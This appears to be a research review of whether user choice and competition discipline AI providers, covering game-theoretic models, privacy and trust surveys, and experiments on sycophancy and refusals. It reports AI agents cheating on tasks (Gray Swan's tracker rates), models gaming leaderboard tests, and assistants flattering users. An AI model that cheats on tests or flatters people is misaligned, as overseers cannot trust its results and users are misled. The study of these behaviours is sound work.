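Collina and colleagues do not discuss countries, so applying their model to them is inference. Providers in rival countries probably have opposed aims on some questions. For example, a Chinese provider might want users to accept Beijing's position in a territorial dispute, while an American provider might want them to accept Washington's. A user who only wants the facts would then be in the same position as the doctor, with opposing biases that can cancel. A second American provider might add little on this question.

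However, the providers' biases must be opposed, not just different, to offset each other. If an American provider favours its advertisers and a Chinese one favours its government, neither bias offsets the other. Providers in any country also gain when users spend more time and money on their products, and their models can end up flattering users or cheating on tests. A foreign competitor with the same faults does not offset them.

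The proof also assumes that each provider is free to give honest advice, because it relies on some provider gaining by switching to it. A provider's jurisdiction can remove that freedom. If Chinese law keeps a provider from discussing a subject, that provider can't win users by being frank about it. The country that gives a provider a usefully different aim may therefore prevent it from competing on the questions where the difference matters.

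### Many users, and assistants that know who they are

Real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several users, each of whom picks one provider. The new condition requires each provider's utility to be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' terms for her action.

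If providers can use a different conversation rule for each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider that knows only what the relevant providers all know. This is because a provider can win over one badly served user by giving her better advice, without changing what it tells everyone else.

This protection can disappear if each provider must offer everyone the same model. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, Ann and Ben both need the same piece of information. One provider gains 1 point if Ann finds the right answer and 2 if Ben gives up. The other gains 1 if Ben finds the answer and 2 if Ann gives up. If either provider tells everyone the truth, both users succeed and each provider gets 1. If both stay silent, both users give up and each provider gets 2, so both stay silent even though each user has a provider that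 gains when that user succeeds. With personalised models, the first provider would tell only Ann and the second would tell only Ben.

A new user can also lead a provider to stop informing an existing one. Collina and colleagues show that this may happen when the provider offers everyone the same model and would rather keep the new user ignorant. If the provider personalises its models, existing users keep their guarantee whoever arrives.

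The paper counts open-weight models and anonymous access among the cases where everyone gets the same rule. A Canadian who runs DeepSeek's model at home to keep her data out of China may therefore be giving up the protection that personalisation through an account would offer. But personalisation helps in the paper's model only because users judge advice correctly. If users reward agreement instead, personalisation makes it easier to tailor flattery to them.

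Providers that offer everyone the same model can still serve users well under a stricter condition. Some group of providers must each have goals that are a weighted mix of users' goals, and every user must have positive weight with at least one provider in the group. If these providers can also reveal everything they know, it is in their interest to be honest.

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against American opinion polls, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Errors were about 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition. The theorem multiplies this error by a factor that depends on the models available. With a single model, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two more models cut it by orders of magnitude. Among the ideological groups, very conservative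 Americans were consistently the hardest to match.

These tests use a model's answers to poll questions as a proxy for what its provider wants. The proxy is weak because a company may want users to do something that never shows up in those answers. The researchers also measured average errors, while the theorems apply only if the worst error is bounded.

### Users, developers and regulators who copy what works

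Another group of models uses evolutionary game theory, in which players sometimes copy others who are doing better instead of calculating a best response, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies this to three populations: users, who either trust and adopt an AI system or refuse it; developers, who either pay for safety or skip it; and regulators, who either pay to enforce the rules or don't.

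The table shows the payoffs when a user adopts, using values from the researchers' low-cost simulations. Safety reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing and another 0.5 when it punishes a developer.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
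| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | Less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | Less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still pay their costs.

Let x be the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. Compared with an unsafe developer, a safe one avoids the fine whenever it meets both, but always pays for safety. Its advantage is therefore:

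fine × x × z − cost of safety = 1.5xz − 0.5

Safe development spreads only while xz is above one-third. Sales revenue does not appear in this formula because users who trust AI adopt safe and unsafe products alike. Only the fine can make safety profitable, but enforcement costs a regulator money and brings in no extra income, so regulators stop enforcing and developers then stop paying for safety. Users keep adopting AI if an unsafe product is still better than none, and otherwise stop using it.

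Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps for a while. But once developers behave safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe products return. In some simulations, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

What Alalawi and colleagues call discerning users can break the cycle. These users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so a lax regulator loses the 4 points that it would earn from adoption. If all users behave this way, safe development is stable when two conditions hold:

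- the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement (4 > 0.5)
- the fine exceeds the cost of safety (1.5 > 0.5)

When the researchers raised the cost of enforcement to 5, the first condition failed and discerning users could no longer keep development safe. Where even unsafe products were worth having, these users adopted less AI than unconditionally trusting users and so missed out on its benefits.

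In this model, customers put pressure on the regulator, which then puts pressure on the developer. The result depends on the regulator earning money when people use AI. A regulator with a fixed public budget would lose no money if people stopped using it.

Of these models, this one comes closest to representing the choice of an AI provider by jurisdiction, since users decide according to the quality of public oversight. But they can only accept or refuse AI, not switch from a badly regulated provider to a well regulated one. Alalawi and colleagues leave that choice, and competition between regulatory blocs, to future work. They note that developers might also move to countries whose rules suit them better, which would counteract users' moves toward stricter jurisdictions.

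### Paying for information

Discerning users need to know which developers are safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) replaces the regulator with news media. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free outlet that guesses at random, or pay for a good outlet that correctly identifies a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q.

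Someone who follows the good outlet adopts a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If each adoption earns the developer b, safety brings in an extra (2q − 1) × b from each follower. It brings in nothing extra from other users, who treat both kinds of product alike. If safety costs c, the payoffs imply that it pays only when:

share of users who follow the good outlet > c / ((2q − 1) × b)

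With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, values that the researchers used in their simulations, the required shares are:

| Accuracy of the good outlet | Share of users who must follow it |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 60% | Impossible (125%) |

A minority of informed customers can therefore keep developers acting safely, but only if their information is good. An outlet that is right half the time has no effect, however many people follow it. If it is wrong more often than right, its followers make unsafe development more profitable. This could happen with a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by test scores. If a model raises its score by cheating on the tests, even careful customers who pick the top-ranked model reward the cheating.

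Users also tend to stop paying for information about safety once most developers are safe. Suppose the good outlet is 90 per cent accurate and costs 0.05, and a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Following the outlet then beats adopting everything only while more than about 12 per cent of developers are unsafe. Below that share, users stop checking and adopt everything. Unsafe developers take advantage of them, losses mount, and users start paying for information again, so safety in this model rises and falls in cycles.

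The market can also collapse, with all developers unsafe and no users adopting. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended this way. In simulations of smaller populations, where players sometimes tried a strategy at random, the market could recover.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model the outlets are self-interested too. An outlet that investigates is always right. One that doesn't saves the cost but is wrong with probability p. Investigating therefore pays when:

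p × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

If media outlets investigate developers and users act on their reports, an unsafe developer sells nothing. Safe development is then stable without a regulator, as long as safety costs less than the developer earns from a sale. If the outlets investigate regulators instead, stability again requires affordable enforcement and a fine larger than the cost of safety.

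The two media models reach different conclusions about whether safety can last, mainly because they give users different options. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, users must either follow the media or refuse AI, and following the media does not lower their payoff. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, users can adopt AI without consulting the media, and this is how the decline in safety begins. That assumption is closer to the real market, since anyone can open a chatbot without having read about its maker.

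Investigative outlets may have a similar problem. With an investigation cost of 0.5, the reward and penalty must together exceed 1 to make investigating worthwhile if an outlet that doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, but must exceed 10 if it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Balabanova and colleagues hold this error rate fixed. In practice, an outlet that calls every product safe would be wrong less often as products became safer, so the incentive to investigate would shrink. The penalty for a wrong report also depends on the truth coming out later, which may never happen with a hidden model flaw.

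In both media models, an unsafe product harms only the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that harms to other people, such as biased decisions against minority groups, would need a substantially different model.

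## What users say they want in surveys and choice experiments

Both media models leave out what real users know and care about when they pick an assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month.

Zou recruited participants in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Such people are not typical, so she weighted their answers to match the population of AI users, who are younger and better educated than adults in general. For example, if the sample has half as many older users as it should, each of them counts double. She estimated the makeup of that population by combining census counts for each age and education group with survey estimates of how many people in each group use AI.

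After weighting, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of respondents, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Of the eight assistants in the survey, only DeepSeek was from outside the United States, and it was the main assistant for 0.6 per cent of respondents.

Weighting by age and education may not remove every difference between a sample and the population. In Zou's sample, 32 per cent of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, counting plans paid for by an employer or school. Worldwide, about 8 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Americans can better afford a subscription, which may explain some of the gap, but people who answer online surveys for money may also be keener on AI than most people. Zou works for Profound, a company that sells businesses data on how AI assistants present their brands.

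### Turning choices into dollars

Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its model on them, and whether the answers contain sponsored content.

Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each plan a score:

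V = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsorship + β₄ × price

The first three variables are 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that someone picks plan A over plan B is then:

e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The researcher estimates the weights β that best fit people's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the price weight gives the price cut that would offset the feature.

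Zou's results imply weights of roughly −0.448 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar of monthly price. If two plans are identical except that plan A allows human review, A scores 0.448 lower and 39 per cent of people choose it. Making A $11.20 a month cheaper raises its score by 0.04 × 11.20 = 0.448, so people again split evenly between the plans. Avoiding human review is therefore worth about $11.20 a month to them.

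| Feature to avoid | Value per month | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Users put the lowest value on keeping their data out of training, although Zou points out that training gets most of the public and regulatory attention. They object much more to a person reading what they wrote. Meeting that objection could make alignment harder, because providers use human reviewers to investigate misuse and find faults in their models.

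Nobody in the experiment paid anything, so the dollar values depend on how people responded to hypothetical prices. An extra dollar a month made people only about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. If real buyers were twice as sensitive to price and cared just as much about privacy, all three values would halve. Zou also left the "neither" answers out of the estimate, so the values describe people who would take one of the plans.

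### Concern about privacy and action on it

More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. But about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant was trained on those conversations, and only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used: temporary chats, deleting their history, memory controls, using the assistant while signed out, and paying for privacy. People who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more measures than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information rather than because they don't care.

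This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Knowing the policy has the same effect as a two-point increase in concern, which is half the difference between the least and most concerned users. That full four-point difference corresponds to about 0.67 protective measures. People who already intend to protect their privacy may be more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone else about it might change little. Together, the factors in Zou's analysis explained 18 per cent of the variation in protective behaviour.

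Other surveys also find that people use products they distrust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Of these, 49 per cent used chatbots, although 71 per cent thought AI would make their personal data less secure and 59 per cent distrusted the companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Use and distrust have both grown. According to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27 to 36 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026. Chatbot use rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026.

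Worried users can also use AI less instead of changing provider. In a June 2026 King's College London survey in Britain, the most common reason for limiting AI use was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, at 29 per cent. If people cut back on every assistant, no provider gains by treating data better than its rivals.

### Which assistants users trust

Zou also asked respondents to rank the assistants by how much they trusted them. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT, 66 per cent put Claude above Gemini, and 60 per cent put ChatGPT above Gemini.

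People who used Claude trusted it more than people who had only heard of it. Of its users, 76 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of non-users who knew of it. That gap of 35 points was wider than ChatGPT's, which was 24 points. Non-users were more willing to trust the larger brands, with 54 per cent ranking ChatGPT in their top three and 60 per cent ranking Gemini.

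Zou describes trust in the smaller assistants as earned through use, but acknowledges that the survey cannot rule out the reverse, that people try Claude because they already trust it. Which comes first matters for market discipline. If trust comes from use, a company gains little from good conduct until customers have tried its product, and even then they mostly learn how it behaves while they are using it. If people instead try an assistant because they trust its maker, a reputation for good conduct brings in customers directly.

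### Reasons for choosing and leaving

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people why they had adopted each AI assistant they used. They advertised the survey in late 2025, mainly in technology groups on Reddit and through professional networks. Their main comparisons use 237 respondents. Of those who gave full details about themselves, 28 per cent were software developers and about 80 per cent used AI daily. The results therefore describe enthusiasts, and some assistants had very few users in the sample.

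Respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing a chatbot from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest (4.06), and DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from other people highest (4.02). Claude's users gave their highest ratings to suitability for work tasks (3.84) and answer quality (3.80). Grok's 26 users rated its policy on what it will and won't discuss highest (3.69), the closest any group came to choosing on political grounds. None of the nine reasons concerned a provider's country, data handling, contracts or safety record, so the survey didn't measure how much these matter.

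Awan and colleagues found that 82 per cent of respondents used two or more assistants, and concluded that switching costs are negligible. But someone can easily add Claude and still find it hard to give up ChatGPT. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43 per cent relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. About 43 per cent said they would keep their plan, 22 per cent would downgrade, 20 per cent would switch to a competitor and 14 per cent would stop using AI tools. OpenAI would therefore lose about 57 per cent of these subscriptions. This implies a price elasticity of −2.3, meaning that demand would fall by about 2.3 per cent for each one per cent rise in price.

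Zou's results imply a very different elasticity. In her experiment, raising the price of a $20 plan by 25 per cent, or $5, would lower the chance of choosing it by about five percentage points. If half of people chose the plan before, it would lose a tenth of its buyers, an elasticity of about −0.4. If Zou's respondents had been as sensitive to price as the ChatGPT subscribers claimed to be, the $11.20 they would pay to avoid human review would shrink to about $2. The samples and questions differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure until it can be compared with what people actually pay.

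When Awan and colleagues asked 170 respondents what frustrated them most, 22 per cent mentioned made-up facts and 15 per cent mentioned censorship, such as needless refusals. Only five people, or 3 per cent, complained of sycophancy. The researchers grouped the answers themselves, without an independent check, so the counts are rough. They suggest that users would press companies to make fewer errors and refuse less, but would press only weakly for less flattery. Fewer refusals improve alignment if the requests are harmless, but worsen it if users are asking for help with something like a scam.

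### The provider's country

Polls seem to show widespread distrust of foreign providers. *8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of respondents in six EU countries didn't trust American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93 per cent didn't trust Chinese ones. The pollsters surveyed at least 1,000 adults in each of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain in March 2026 (bne IntelliNews, *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports*, 2026).

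People give nearly the opposite answer when Morning Consult asks whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing". Laughlin reports ChatGPT's net trust, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, for five of the same six countries in spring 2026. It ranged from +20 in France to +36 in Spain, and had risen by two to five points in each country over the year. Many Europeans apparently distrust American companies with their data in general but have a good opinion of the American assistant they know.

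The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan and then the United States. Since few people outside Japan have used a Japanese assistant, Japan's ranking probably reflects what people think of the country rather than of its AI. Over three-quarters said it was important to keep their data in their own country. But most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

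Some people distinguish between the country that made a model and the country that holds their data. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reports a 2025 survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis, in which 71 per cent of American respondents and 87 per cent of those in the EU were willing to use Chinese models. More than half said they would use them only on computers outside Chinese control. That condition protects their data but doesn't change how the company trained the model, as with the Canadian who runs DeepSeek at home.

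Polls about real products can't separate the effect of the country of origin from the effect of the product. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) separated them in *The persuasive power of large language models* by giving everyone the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some participants that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Before using it, the 403 American participants rated how much they trusted its competence and intentions. The model then spent three rounds arguing against their view on government surveillance or social media.

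The Chinese label lowered trust in the model's intentions by 0.26 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw the American label would therefore report more trust than one who saw the Chinese label about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The label made no difference to trust in the model's competence and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Participants moved an average of about 10 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers could rule out all but a small difference between the labels.

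Liu and colleagues did not let participants choose a model, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would avoid a Chinese one. Slight distrust might determine which of two equally good assistants people choose, but be too weak to outweigh a better product or a lower price. The result on persuasion suggests that people who keep using a foreign assistant despite distrusting it are no less open to its influence.

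Chinese users show a similar preference for their own country's AI. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China in early 2025 who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents trusted DeepSeek's competence slightly more than ChatGPT's, by 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was larger, at 0.38, for emotional trust, such as being willing to confide in the assistant.

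DeepSeek's advantage depended on how much respondents trusted the Chinese government's management of AI. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek scored 3.68 for emotional trust and ChatGPT 3.25, on a five-point scale. Among those with low trust, the scores were 3.20 and 3.11. These respondents somewhat resemble the discerning users in Alalawi and colleagues' model, who judge an AI product by its regulator. But their trust helps alignment only if the government they trust makes DeepSeek safer. People in China need workarounds to reach ChatGPT, which may have made it seem less dependable or more exotic, and Huang and colleagues could not separate the effect of this restricted access from the effect of ChatGPT's origin.

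None of these surveys measures how much more users would pay for a provider based in a particular country. A choice experiment like Zou's could do so if each imaginary plan also stated where the company was based and which government could demand the user's data. Until someone runs one, we can't say whether the translator in Berlin would pay an extra $1 or $10 a month for a European assistant.

### The provider's politics

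American opinion of OpenAI has become more partisan. Its reputation score in an annual Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 most visible brands and OpenAI 68th.

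A partisan split can weaken market discipline, because the same conduct may drive away one party's supporters and attract the other's. If OpenAI lost 100,000 Democratic subscribers over a military contract and gained 100,000 Republican ones, it would have as many subscribers as before, though the new mix of customers might want different things from the model.

Most people's opinions of these companies are also weak or absent. Laughlin found that 73 per cent of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, compared with 80 per cent for xAI and 44 per cent for OpenAI. OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points over the year to April 2026, which includes the ChatGPT boycott, while Perplexity's fell by 5.4 points without any comparable controversy.

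Partisans seem to choose different AI assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI models, some seeing the brand names and others neutral labels. Democrats and Republicans differed in their choices, and people picked the same model again 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice.

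The paper converts this into a "persistence bonus" in the same kind of logit that Zou used. The bonus is ln(0.71 × 3 ÷ 0.29), or 1.99, meaning people were about seven times as likely to repeat their last choice as to pick any particular alternative. The calculation assumes that they would otherwise like all four models equally, so it counts a real preference for one model as persistence. The larger risk described in the paper is that if companies train on feedback from politically different audiences, their models will diverge, much as newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's analysis.

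Learning that an assistant is politically biased may make people more cautious than learning that it is Chinese. In an experiment with 2,144 participants, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot was biased made it less able to talk them out of misconceptions, even when it was right.

Partisan differences in use can also have causes other than politics. Bloom and Makridis found that American Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, but that the gap disappears after accounting for education, industry and occupation.

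### What users could know about hidden flaws

Users who wanted to choose a provider whose models have fewer hidden flaws would need someone else to look for those flaws. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+. The grades mostly reflect company conduct, such as how a firm assesses risks and what it discloses, so they help users avoid hidden flaws only to the extent that well-run companies make models with fewer of them.

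The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the American security startup Gray Swan, directly measures one such flaw by testing how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

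All five models come from American companies, so knowing that a provider is American would barely help a user predict how often its model cheats. Even among Google's models the rate varies widely, and casual users often don't know which of a company's models is answering them.

It is unclear whether ordinary users consult either rating, but the surveys give reason to doubt that many do. About 60 per cent of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, even though that is easier to find out than how often it cheats. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, providers benefit from being safe only if enough users follow an accurate source.

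Users are unlikely to rely on the companies' own word instead. Only 13 per cent of Americans in Laughlin's survey agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products. General trust in an assistant may also be a poor guide to its hidden flaws. In June 2026, most of Zou's respondents who ranked both assistants put Claude above ChatGPT on trust, but in December Gray Swan found that OpenAI's latest model cheated less often than Anthropic's. However, the companies had released new models in between, and people also trust assistants for other reasons.

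## Experiments on which AI behaviour users reward

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they want AI to have. But a truthful assistant sometimes has to tell users they are wrong, and experiments can show whether they still like the assistant afterwards.

### Approval against condemnation

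In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel, such as one about excluding somebody, and discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the model instructed to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

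Participants who got the approving version of the model said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher and trusted it more. But they were about a point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) adds an experiment with imaginary quarrels and an analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. In the letters, 75 per cent of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Participants often called the approving model "objective" or "fair". In the 2025 preprint, they did so about as often as other participants did for the critical model, and users can't punish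 a company for flattery they don't recognise.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, so the experiment shows that people prefer a model with roughly the usual amount of approval to one that condemns them, but not that they want more approval than they already get.

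### Ordinary flattery against extra flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effect of making a chatbot more sycophantic. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For most decisions, they then talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes before choosing. One behaved like an ordinary assistant, and the other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

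The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the other chatbot.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65 per cent of participants wanted the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points.

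These effects are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. But they are strong evidence against the idea that extra flattery wins customers in tasks like these, because the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last effect is a gain of only about a tenth of a point.

The ordinary chatbot was also more helpful. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate than people who had no chatbot. Across all 30 tasks, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it gave both sides information they had missed. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them only 0.03 closer.

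### Why the results differ

The two experiments cover different parts of the range from harsh to fawning. Naveed and Fain covered more of that range in a single design. They tested four versions of one OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter heavily, while the fourth got no special instructions. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and 198 others each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

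Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the two flattering versions no better than the ordinary version, which was already flattering. On one benchmark, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the accuracy-first version. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the ordinary version was right 60 per cent of the time and the accuracy-first version 82 per cent. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small preference for flattery.

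In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots: one affirmed their views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

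| Experiment | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Which users preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's behaviour | Approves about as often as commercial models | More flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Impartial, or challenges the user | Affirms the user's views | More flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary model | More flattering |
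| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to flatter | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Told to support the user's leaning | Less flattering, very slightly |

The simplest reading is that users' approval of an assistant rises with flattery up to about the level they are used to, then levels off. If so, a provider that made its assistant much more candid than its rivals' would risk losing users, and one that made it more flattering would gain little, so customer pressure would keep flattery roughly at its current level.

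What users reward probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. Bad advice about a tax estimate cost Conlon and Schwardmann's participants a bonus, whereas someone upset about a quarrel may want comfort more than an accurate judgement of who was right. The researchers warn that flattery could do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity.

The appeal of flattery in personal conversations doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with an affirming chatbot felt more and more understood by it, and by the end were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with an impartial chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that tracked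 only how much users liked the product would miss this downside.

Users object to some kinds of flattery, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it released a fawning update of GPT-4o. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less, while those who found it excited trusted it more. How uncritically it agreed with them had almost no relation to trust. A company could therefore satisfy its critics by removing the gushing compliments but keeping the uncritical agreement, which misleads people more.

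### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records of real conversations to measure how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make such requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused and answered users would overstate the effect of refusals. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message, but the gap shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked.

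The method relies on the randomness of language models, which may refuse a message once and answer the same message another time. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode involving hypnosis, and the model refused nine times. Chance largely determined which user got the episode, much like random assignment in an experiment.

Few requests recur word for word, so Kireyev also compared similar ones statistically. From the content and riskiness of each opening message, the method estimates e, the chance that the model refuses, and m, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered. Y is 1 if the user did send another message and 0 otherwise. The effect of a refusal is then:

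[sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of w × (Y − m)] ÷ number of refused conversations, where w = e ÷ (1 − e)

The first sum measures how far refused users fell short of the prediction. The second corrects for mistakes in the prediction, and gives most weight to answered requests that the model was likely to refuse. In one of the refused hypnosis conversations, the prediction m was 0.29 and the user left, which adds −0.29 to the first sum. The user who got the episode also left, although m was 0.37. This suggests that the prediction was too high for such requests, so the second sum reduces the estimated loss from refusal.

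Kireyev applied this to two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and analysed only opening messages that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. Two samples came from WildChat, one of general traffic and one with risky requests added. Thirteen combinations of model and sample had enough data for a usable estimate.

| Model | Sample | Effect of a refusal on continuing (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
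| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, extra risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, extra risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, extra risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
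| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, extra risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, extra risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
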